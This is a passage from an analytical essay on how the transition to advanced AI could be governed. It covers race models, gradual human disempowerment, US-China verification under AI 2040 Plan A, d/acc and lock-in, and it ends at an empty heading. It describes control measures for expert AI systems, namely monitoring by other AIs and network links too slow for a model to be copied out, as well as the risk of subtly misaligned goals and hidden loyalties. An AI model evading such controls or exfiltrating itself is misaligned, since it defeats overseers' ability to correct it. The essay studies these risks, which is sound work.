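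An evolutionary future also need not be bad. Assadi defines it by who chose it, and leaves open whether it would be worth living in. Today's world came largely from evolution and contains a great deal that is good. But fitness and goodness are different properties, and competition would produce something near the best available future only if the two matched very closely.

### Racing to build the first advanced AI

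The argument about selection covers thousands of years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to a case closer to the decisions of today's AI companies, a race that might last only a few years, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. A weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4 scores 0.2, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 60% instead of the 20% it would have been if the stronger team had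 won.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams cut safety even though a disaster would harm them too. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases occur half the time with two teams and only a fifth of the time with five, so with more teams, cutting precautions adds less risk while the gain in the chance of winning is just as large. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, each team's safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*),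 with *n* the number of teams (or complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1). Safety falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with *μ*, because a team gains little from recklessness when skill varies widely.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where *μ* = 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
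|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everybody's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Extra teams make a narrow lead more likely. AI companies now publish benchmark scores for their models, and groups such as METR measure them independently, so the real race is probably closer to the case where capabilities are public (the bottom row) than to the case where nobody knows them (the top row).

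The pattern has exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. If skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own.

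These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions that coming first is decisive and that every precaution slows a team down. If customers avoid unreliable systems, or if safety work also makes an AI system more useful, companies have less reason to cut precautions. Still, the model shows that teams can knowingly run a large risk that all of them would prefer to avoid.

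### How many teams stay in the race

If having more teams makes the race more dangerous, it matters how many can afford to take part. One version of the all-pay contest, a model in which every competitor spends resources but only the winner gets the prize, suggests that very few teams will be able to.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, and a team's chance of winning is 0.8 × its own effort ÷ (10 + everyone's total effort). Team A pays $1 billion for each unit of effort and team B pays $1.6 billion. Each wants the best chance of winning, so long as it doesn't expect to lose money. A breaks even when total effort reaches 70 units, and B at 40. A therefore puts in 70 units and B stays out. A has a 70% chance of winning but expects no profit, because it has spent $70 billion, the full expected value of its winnings.

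The result depends on what the teams want. If A tries to maximise its profit, it spends less, which allows B to stay in the race. A then puts in about 19 units of effort and B about 21. Teams with identical costs can also all stay in. These conditions seem closer to the present, when several companies are spending heavily and none has driven the others out.

A small field would be only partly reassuring. The contest includes no choice about safety, so we can't use it to judge how careful the survivors would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities still face a 42% chance of disaster in the example above.

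### When institutions no longer need people

Both models end when somebody builds the AI. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described how people could lose control after that, without a decisive winner or a sudden disaster. They called this gradual disempowerment.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on human labour and support. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, who can leave, and customers, who have wages to spend. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, even if nobody has decided to neglect anyone. A company that keeps human managers makes decisions more slowly than rivals that use AI, so it hands more decisions to AI. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them and less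 reason to worry about strikes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the process would affect three areas at once. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and their part in decisions. In culture, AI-generated material would increasingly shape what they believe and want. In politics, the state would no longer need democratic participation to be effective. These changes would reinforce one another, and after a certain point people could no longer reverse them.

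Several economists accept much of the economic premise. One of them, Anton Korinek, explains in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that land was the scarce resource for most of history, so landowners held power and most people lived at subsistence. Industry made labour scarce, which raised living standards about twentyfold in advanced countries. If AI makes labour as easy to reproduce as machinery, workers lose the advantage that scarcity gave them. In one of Korinek's simulations, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse, so people could easily mistake the early rise for proof that the worries were unfounded.

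Restrepo (2025), in a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages themselves don't have to fall. If total wages doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, workers would be richer, but their share of income would be a fiftieth of what it was. Workers could therefore live well while having very little bargaining power.

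### Replies to gradual disempowerment

Daron Acemoglu, perhaps the most prominent sceptic among economists, doubts that AI will have such large effects. According to Korinek, Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so his forecast is weak evidence that people will remain indispensable. Korinek gives a better reason to expect delay, which is that only about 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work and automating the rest would require enormous numbers of robots.

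Other economists argue from comparative advantage that people could keep working even if AI were better at everything, as long as AI had more valuable things to do. In the same way, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on a case. Kulveit answers in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that the argument assumes the lawyer can't copy herself. If she could run another copy for a dollar an hour, no secretary who typed at her speed could charge more than that. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might pay thousands of times less than the minimum wage. Employers might then not hire them at all, because somebody so slow would be too much trouble to work with.

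*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a more optimistic writer, adds that a labour market can keep everybody employed and still become worse for workers. Kulveit's argument depends on whether workers could do any damage by withdrawing their labour.

If wages dwindle, people could live on shares in AI companies, or governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. Either would solve the problem of income, and some such policy is probably necessary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without one, a narrow group such as the owners of AI labs and data centres will capture most of the gains. But this income would be less secure than a wage, because it would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer need anything from those who receive it. Kulveit points out that a property right is often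 just an entry in a database that a state has agreed to enforce. Mowshowitz asks in *Dos Capital* why anyone should expect governments to respect human property indefinitely, or expect AIs to own no property themselves.

Some economists sympathise with Kulveit's complaint that their field takes such things for granted. One who commented on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* broadly agreed, and added that papers on the subject are very hard to publish because reviewers hate unfamiliar assumptions. So the scarcity of published models that drop the usual assumptions is weak evidence that economists find those assumptions sound.

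*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a deeper objection. It accepts that AI could concentrate power among capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think that all humans would lose power, provided that AI systems do what their owners want. The few dozen people who might control the leading companies and governments could talk to each other and would have excellent advisers, so it is hard to see why they would compete until they were all powerless. This argument seems right, and it makes the complete disempowerment of humanity look less likely. But permanent control by a few dozen people would still fail even a modest standard for a good transition.

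Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. In them, feedback always makes matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. But people in real societies act on what they expect, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money. Jedlička predicts that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, which might slow, redirect or reverse the technology's spread.

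Jedlička has good historical grounds for expecting resistance, but whether it would succeed probably depends on timing. Voters and unions have the most influence while the economy still runs on their work, and Korinek's simulation suggests that wages may be rising during those years. People may also become easier to persuade. Kulveit compares humans among far more capable AIs to five-year-olds among adults, who can change a child's wishes without force. If that comparison is even roughly accurate, the right to vote would protect people less than it does today.

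### Mistakes that allow no second attempt

People might recover from a gradual loss of influence if they noticed it early. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about inventions that leave no time for recovery. Assadi cites it when discussing the benefits of a global government.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have made them at home from common materials, and cities might not have survived. Only states can make them because they require rare materials and large facilities, which is a fact of physics that nobody chose.

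Bostrom thinks the danger comes from the combination of such a technology and the way the world is now organised. States can't reliably stop every individual from using the weapon, no one can reliably enforce global agreements, and at least a few people among billions would use it. He suggests that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless those conditions change.

Nobody would be left to learn from an error that ended civilisation, and past survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Imagine that each major invention carries a 1% risk of ending civilisation. A society would have a 61% chance of surviving fifty of them, and if it did, its history would look just like that of a society in no danger. Its chance of surviving a hundred would be only 37%. Competition adds to the danger because a cautious country that declines to develop a risky technology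 can't prevent its rivals from developing it.

This argument assumes that the urn contains a black ball, and nobody knows whether it does. Inventors also have some idea of what they are about to create, so they can test a dangerous technology in a restricted setting or build defences first. The argument therefore supports examining particular technologies before release much more strongly than it supports controlling invention in general. Krier's ban on any "recipe for ruin" follows the same logic.

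### Hanson's case for keeping rivals

Bostrom's remedies would require far more policing and much stronger global governance. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to fear that even a well-designed world government would go wrong. According to Assadi, Hanson argues that bodies, machines, legal systems, software and firms all tend to "rot" as they age. For example, a firm that has patched the same software for thirty years finds every change slow and risky. This does little lasting harm in a competitive market, because customers move to a younger firm, but a world government would have no younger rival to replace it.

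The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, has a related fear that a global totalitarian state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and that its people and rulers would have no freer country to learn from. Stagnation might even help it last, since a regime that forbids all change doesn't have to work out which changes threaten it.

Bostrom can reply that a singleton could be small and let firms, cities and regions compete below it. Competition would keep them in good condition, but it would not replace a failing authority above them. An agency with a single task, such as preventing engineered pandemics, would have less opportunity to oppress people, but it could still decay unnoticed for decades. In most years nobody would attempt an attack, so a useless agency would look the same as an excellent one.

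Hanson's argument is serious, but it compares the slow decay of a monopoly with the ordinary failures of competitors. If one competitor's failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to replace it. Competition is therefore most valuable when failures are small and frequent, and central control is easiest to justify when a single failure could not be recovered from.

Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising than a world government. Several powers would agree on a few limits and keep competing in everything else, so each could still learn from the others and outperform any that decayed. But every member would have something to gain by breaking the agreement.

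## What a deliberate plan would have to achieve

An agreement that every member could gain by breaking will last only if something deters them from breaking it. A plan for advanced AI has to solve this problem and several others. Its makers have to foresee the danger, agree on what they want, make their promises credible, check that everybody keeps them, and correct the plan when it turns out to be wrong. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would have about a one-in-three chance. In practice the steps affect one another. For example, states that can inspect each other can more easily make credible promises.

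### Why rational states fail to reach a bargain

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so governments should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. Assadi uses Fearon's answer to work out when rival powers could coordinate on technology.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Both believe the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The first state expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

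One obstacle to such a division is private information. If the first state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%, it expects 75 from a war and won't settle for less. Its rival, which still puts that chance at 60%, won't concede more than 70. Revealing the weapon might close the gap, but it would also help the rival prepare against it. Just claiming to have a weapon wouldn't convince the rival, because a state without one would make the same claim. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them.

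The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose the two states divide the territory 60 to 40, and the extra land makes the first state strong enough to win a later war with 80% probability. It would then expect 70 from fighting and could demand at least that much, leaving the second state with between 10 and 30. Since the second state can expect 30 by fighting today, it may fight now, even though both sides would prefer the 60–40 division if the first state could commit to it.

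A race to build advanced AI has a similar structure. The country that is behind has to worry about what the leader will demand once its lead has made it more powerful, while the leader has to worry that its rival will use any pause to catch up in secret.

### Deposits and rigged software

Jon Hovi and collaborators proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break the rules. Assadi suggests that deposits could secure other agreements, including peace treaties. A deposit deters cheating if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is larger than the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $50 billion and inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than $100 billion, which is a lot of money but within reach of rich countries. A country that expected superintelligence to give it permanent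 dominance would weigh its deposit against a much larger prize, and it might be able to take the deposit back after winning. Deposits therefore look more useful against small violations than against an attempt to win outright.

Cryptography could help with private information. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might one day prove that it had kept to a training limit without disclosing its model. Assadi also considers better lie detectors, which could let leaders show how determined they are, but warns that technology may improve deception just as much.

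A more ambitious idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. Each side would have to trust a machine that its opponent had helped to design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult that could be. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads under inspection. A detector would compare each object with a trusted sample and display only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors could confirm it was a warhead without learning how it was built. Contestants had to write detector software that looked correct to expert readers but would pass fakes as real.

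The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a short, readable program that changed how much of the measurement data the detector analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to take credit for disarming while keeping its weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, reported the result in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* and added that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such software. Choosing equipment at random and taking some of it apart can expose tampered hardware, but experts had not agreed on an equivalent for code.

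The contest tested whether people could find a trick by reading a program. Mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires would be a stronger check, and AI has made them much easier to produce. But somebody still has to write the specification, and both countries have to be sure the machine in the data centre is running the program they checked.

### Fishing in turns

People sometimes solve these problems without an outside enforcer. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing their waters. They agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. Elinor Ostrom, whose work on shared resources encourages Krier, made the case well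 known.

The arrangement was easy to police. A fisher who stayed too long at a good spot would meet the person whose turn was next, who had every reason to object. Nobody had to collect statistics or pay an inspector. A cheat gained at most one day's better catch and still had to live among the people they had cheated.

Cooperation is harder for rival states. A secret AI project doesn't get in anyone's way until it succeeds, and success might let the cheat ignore everyone else from then on. States have nevertheless cooperated without a world government, for instance to protect the ozone layer. The number of parties need not be a problem either, since only two countries lead in AI. The more serious problems are that cheating could bring a large gain and is hard to detect. An agreement on AI would have to make cheating easy to detect and keep any single violation from being decisive.

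### What the United States and China would agree to

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed attempt so far to design such an agreement. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, and wrote it as a year-by-year story because many policies that sound sensible prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but tries to predict what would happen if they did.

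In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to hardlyworking1's summary in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models, while existing ones probably remain in use. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

Daniel Kokotajlo described four principles behind the rules in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

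- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the very rapid progress that could result from AI systems automating AI research.
- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they design and train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread the technology.** Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up, so that no single project gets far ahead.
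- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing.

Checking compliance depends on tracking chips, because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of them and only a few companies can design or make them. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that the two governments would tell those companies to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. The governments would also trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would then move to licensed sites where each country could audit the other. The project also estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each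 new data centre.

Under the last principle, each country would either hold a switch that could disable its rival's new data centres or build its own new ones on foreign soil, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. Either side could then destroy the other's new computers without killing anyone or attacking the other's homeland. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

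### Ten years with expert machines

From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under the shared ceiling on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use these models for research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Nobody would yet know whether the models were trustworthy, so the models would run in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

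Even this slower path would change society very quickly. In the story, economies grow so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. A "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical powers. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Nobody builds superintelligence until after this handover.

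Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down after a decade or two. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might eventually train a dangerous AI on them, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than ten years. As chips and methods improve, cheats would need less hardware, until a few scattered machines were enough. Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The plan therefore has to give alignment research enough time to succeed and still finish while the treaty holds.

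### Whether the deal would hold

The first doubt is whether China would keep to a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that American companies would obey one because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not. China is behind in the best models and the chips that run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. The AI Futures Project starts from the same fact but concludes that a losing country should welcome an enforced tie. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends mainly on whether China could cheat on a large scale without anyone noticing.

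David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, reports that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. A treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on satellites and inspectors, because nobody could check what the computers were doing while they ran. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects checks on data centres to become feasible within a few years but thinks weapons and mobile devices will be much harder to regulate.

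In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also helped write Plan A, describe a simpler scheme in which each company would log all its computing and limit the share it spends on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They conclude that the basic logs could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise research as something else. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a cheating company could achieve with the computing that goes undetected.

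Better verification tools would solve only part of the commitment problem. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders and relative power change. The parties would also still have to trust the inspectors, the initial declarations and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman cites a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. But as Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, being able to check compliance could widen the range of promises governments are willing to make.

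If the agreement collapsed, the world might be worse off than if nobody had signed it. According to *Plan A*, a post that suggests further work on the scenario, Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power built during the slowdown "dry tinder". Governments would have kept it away from dangerous research, but companies could redirect it overnight. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so he wants the new data centres to be easy to destroy.

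That remedy can't fully restore the old situation, because nobody can destroy an algorithm that everyone has read. Plan A tries to get most of its progress from bigger training runs instead of better methods, but the methods would still improve over ten years, and the plan's transparency rule would make them public. A commenter on the announcement post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, recommends policies that people can amend later and objects to full transparency for that reason. Another worries that new techniques could give dangerous capabilities to models that anyone can already download. Limiting the number of chips from the start might solve Davidson's problem more easily and would be simpler to enforce, but it would give up some of the growth that makes the deal attractive.

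Switches that can destroy a rival's computers could also tempt a country to use them first. If both countries could rebuild at about the same speed, neither would gain much from a surprise attack. But a country with more hidden chips than its rival might gain a lot.

Kokotajlo's group estimates a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A, though Friedman cites 3 to 15%, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has revised his estimate since publication. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

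Some alternatives would require less of the two governments. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress builds largely on American work, so slowing American work would also slow China to some extent. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. Before the two countries held a planned dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss the risk of losing control of the most advanced models. Steps like these need much less trust and could build the contacts and technical experience that a larger deal would require, but they would not stop a race by themselves.

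### What can wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that some problems are not worth solving now if advanced AI will soon be better than people at solving them. For example, AI may overtake years of searching for new drugs by hand within weeks. The paper also argues that preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late, has limited value, although a few people should still learn about it.

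Some problems will arise before the AI that could help solve them. A politician or company head could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to undo the coup, because whoever seized power would control that superintelligence. AI that misleads the public might also appear before AI that helps governments deal with it.

The chance to deal with a problem sometimes comes well before the problem does. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may shape how many armed drones they build later. A new treaty on outer space may come within a few years, and the last major one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty. Institutions take years to set up. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, and better AI won't bring elections forward, so the people in charge when superintelligence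 arrives may already be in place.

People can make some agreements only while they don't know who will win the race to advanced AI. Suppose a country believes it has a 20% chance of getting everything. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth far more to it than the last fifth. Its rival could have similar reasons to share before the race ends, but the winner will have no reason to share afterwards.

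But the winner also has no reason to keep an earlier promise. The paper acknowledges that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and expresses hope that AI itself may help. An early deal would therefore have to change what happens before anyone wins, for example by placing data centres in several countries or giving each side access to the other's models. Such measures would be worth much more than a signed promise to be generous later.

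The argument about timing doesn't require a plan for everything. The paper's suggestions include letting civil servants use the best AI tools, deciding what an AI should do if a president's orders conflict with the constitution, and agreeing now on a trigger for emergency measures, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. These steps would be useful in many different futures, so people can start on them without knowing which one is coming.

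### Between free competition and central control

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change which technologies people build rather than how fast they build overall. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving anyone power over others. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things. His examples include better ventilation and early detection of new diseases, software mathematically proved to be secure, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. To illustrate how easier defence can protect freedom, he cites mountainous Switzerland, which has been hard to conquer and has stayed unusually free.

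This is a practical route to the defensive advantage that Assadi considers a way out of an evolutionary future. Its main attraction is that a city can clean the air in its schools without waiting for Beijing or Washington to agree. But a market will supply too little clean air, because it also protects visitors and neighbours who didn't pay for the filters. Some dangers may also favour the attacker however much people invest in defence. If a new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can install equipment, the defence has to be in place before the attack.

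In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and proposed stronger liability rules and, if those proved insufficient, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from three international bodies. Each authorisation would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's on. That would prevent one kind of favouritism, but a group that could threaten to stop everybody's chips would still hold considerable power.

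Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British agency developing negotiation by AI agents, describes two catastrophes to avoid. In one, a single actor dominates everybody. In the other, competition becomes so chaotic that nobody can control where it leads. To avoid both, she looks to coalitions of people and AI systems that cooperate because better bargaining, oversight and secure infrastructure make it worthwhile.

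A coalition of this kind needs to be large, though not everybody has to join. Suppose its members own 70% of the world's computing power and use a tenth of it for safety. They still have 63% to compete with, against 30% for the outsiders. If they own only half, the same precautions leave them with 45% against 50%, and they start to fall behind. Early members would therefore have to divert computing power to safety before anyone knew whether the coalition could win, so each country or company would have a reason to wait for others to join first. A coalition that could outcompete everyone else might also become the dominant power Ammann wants to prevent, so its members would need ways to restrain one another and keep membership open.

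### Whether anyone can steer at all

All of these proposals assume that people have some influence over how technology develops. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue that people have little. They compare technological progress to a stream that runs downhill along the easiest path. Inventors often make the same discovery independently once its prerequisites exist. For instance, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact with each other also developed farming, cities and writing. If incentives favour full automation, Barnett and colleagues expect somebody to build it whatever anyone else decides.

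Drago thinks people can still favour some technologies over others. He called his reply *Technocalvinism* because the view he was answering reminded him of the Calvinist belief that God has already decided who will be saved.

Independent discovery is good evidence that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but weaker evidence about the order in which technologies arrive and the rules under which people use them. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can cause delay, and a delay could greatly change the outcome. Suppose AI will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon in 2030, and a good defence will be ready in 2032. Delaying the AI capability by three years would put the defence in place before the threat, even though both technologies would still arrive, as Barnett and colleagues predict. Their argument therefore counts against plans to do without advanced AI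 forever, but not against much of Buterin's programme. It also gives a reason to doubt that Plan A could hold back superintelligence for a decade, since the incentive to build it would grow every year.

### Plans that lock in their own mistakes

A plan would also have to avoid lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse once established. An authority strong enough to prevent a catastrophe may be strong enough to cause one. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would jointly control almost all the world's advanced chips. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would receive access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Their governments would depend on the US and China to keep sharing, much as people without jobs would depend on governments to keep paying their dividend.

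The plan contains safeguards. Each superpower can check what the other is doing, and there is no single world regulator for anyone to capture. Several companies have comparable models, so no chief executive controls the only large force of expert AI systems. Publishing research also makes it harder to build hidden loyalties into a system. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could challenge a developer in real time. These measures should work well against one company or one government acting alone, but less well if the two governments cooperated against everyone else.

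The handover in 2040 is harder to defend. Giving control of nuclear weapons to an AI that refuses to help with a coup would protect against a corrupt president. But if researchers had made a subtle mistake about the AI's goals, people might have no way to take that control back. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, observes that the scenario gives the impression that the handover will go well but seems deliberately to avoid calling the decision wise. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but Alexander's reasons for hurrying would then pressure everyone to declare it solved.

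Lock-in could also result from individual choices, without anyone planning it. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* imagines believers telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful to their religion. In this scenario, others copy them to show their own devotion, and soon whole communities can no longer change their minds. A rule against this would have to interfere with what people freely ask of their own AI assistants.

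Forethought's paper suggests postponing some irreversible choices, for example by agreeing that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until people have had time to think about who should own them. Plans could also make extraordinary powers expire unless legislatures renew them. But these safeguards conflict with the remedy for the commitment problem, because a government will trust a rival's promise more if the rival can't easily get out of it, and countries that are free to revise an agreement can also abandon it. The conflict is easiest to manage when the binding part is small. Two countries could make a ban on secret training runs very difficult to leave, but stay free to change their minds about taxes, dividends and what kind of society they want.

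## Past transitions that nobody planned

Nobody has tried a plan on the scale of Plan A, so its advocates have to predict how it would work. People who trust undirected change can point to history instead. Farming, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the commercial internet all transformed society without anyone choosing the overall result, and few people today would undo them. But the strength of this evidence also depends on who gained and lost, how long most people waited to be better off, and how much of the improvement came from later reforms.

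### Farming

A field of crops feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming communities grew larger than bands of foragers. In Assadi's account, farmers tended to win fights with foragers over land because there were more of them. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die.

A small difference in population growth is enough for farmers to outnumber foragers. Suppose 100 farmers settle among 1,000 foragers. If the foragers' numbers stay constant and the farmers' grow by half a percent a year, there will be about 1,200 farmers after 500 years. This can happen even if nobody in either group believes that farming is the better life.

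Archaeologists have long argued about whether farming spread mainly because farmers replaced foragers or because foragers copied them. Ancient DNA supports replacement in much of Europe, where most early farmers had ancestors from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. In Anatolia itself, local foragers seem to have taken up farming. They didn't necessarily prefer it, though, since a band losing its hunting grounds may have had little choice.

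Skeletons suggest that the change to farming was bad for people's health. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood. A review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In South Asia, men became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. Researchers have also found more signs of bone disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline in height to a higher risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

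This evidence is disputed. In some regions, height stayed the same or rose. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues also pointed out in 1992 that bones can be misleading. A disease takes time to mark a skeleton, so damaged bones may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others quickly. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers in the Mediterranean were small partly because they had children at shorter intervals, which diverted energy from growth to reproduction. That reading fits Assadi's argument, because a way of life that produces more children can spread even if each person is worse off.

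Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*. They found stunted growth among the first farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations. Deliberate reform can't explain much of the recovery, because for most of that time the region had no authority capable of it. Farming also allowed far more people to exist, which some would count as a benefit in itself.

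### The printing press

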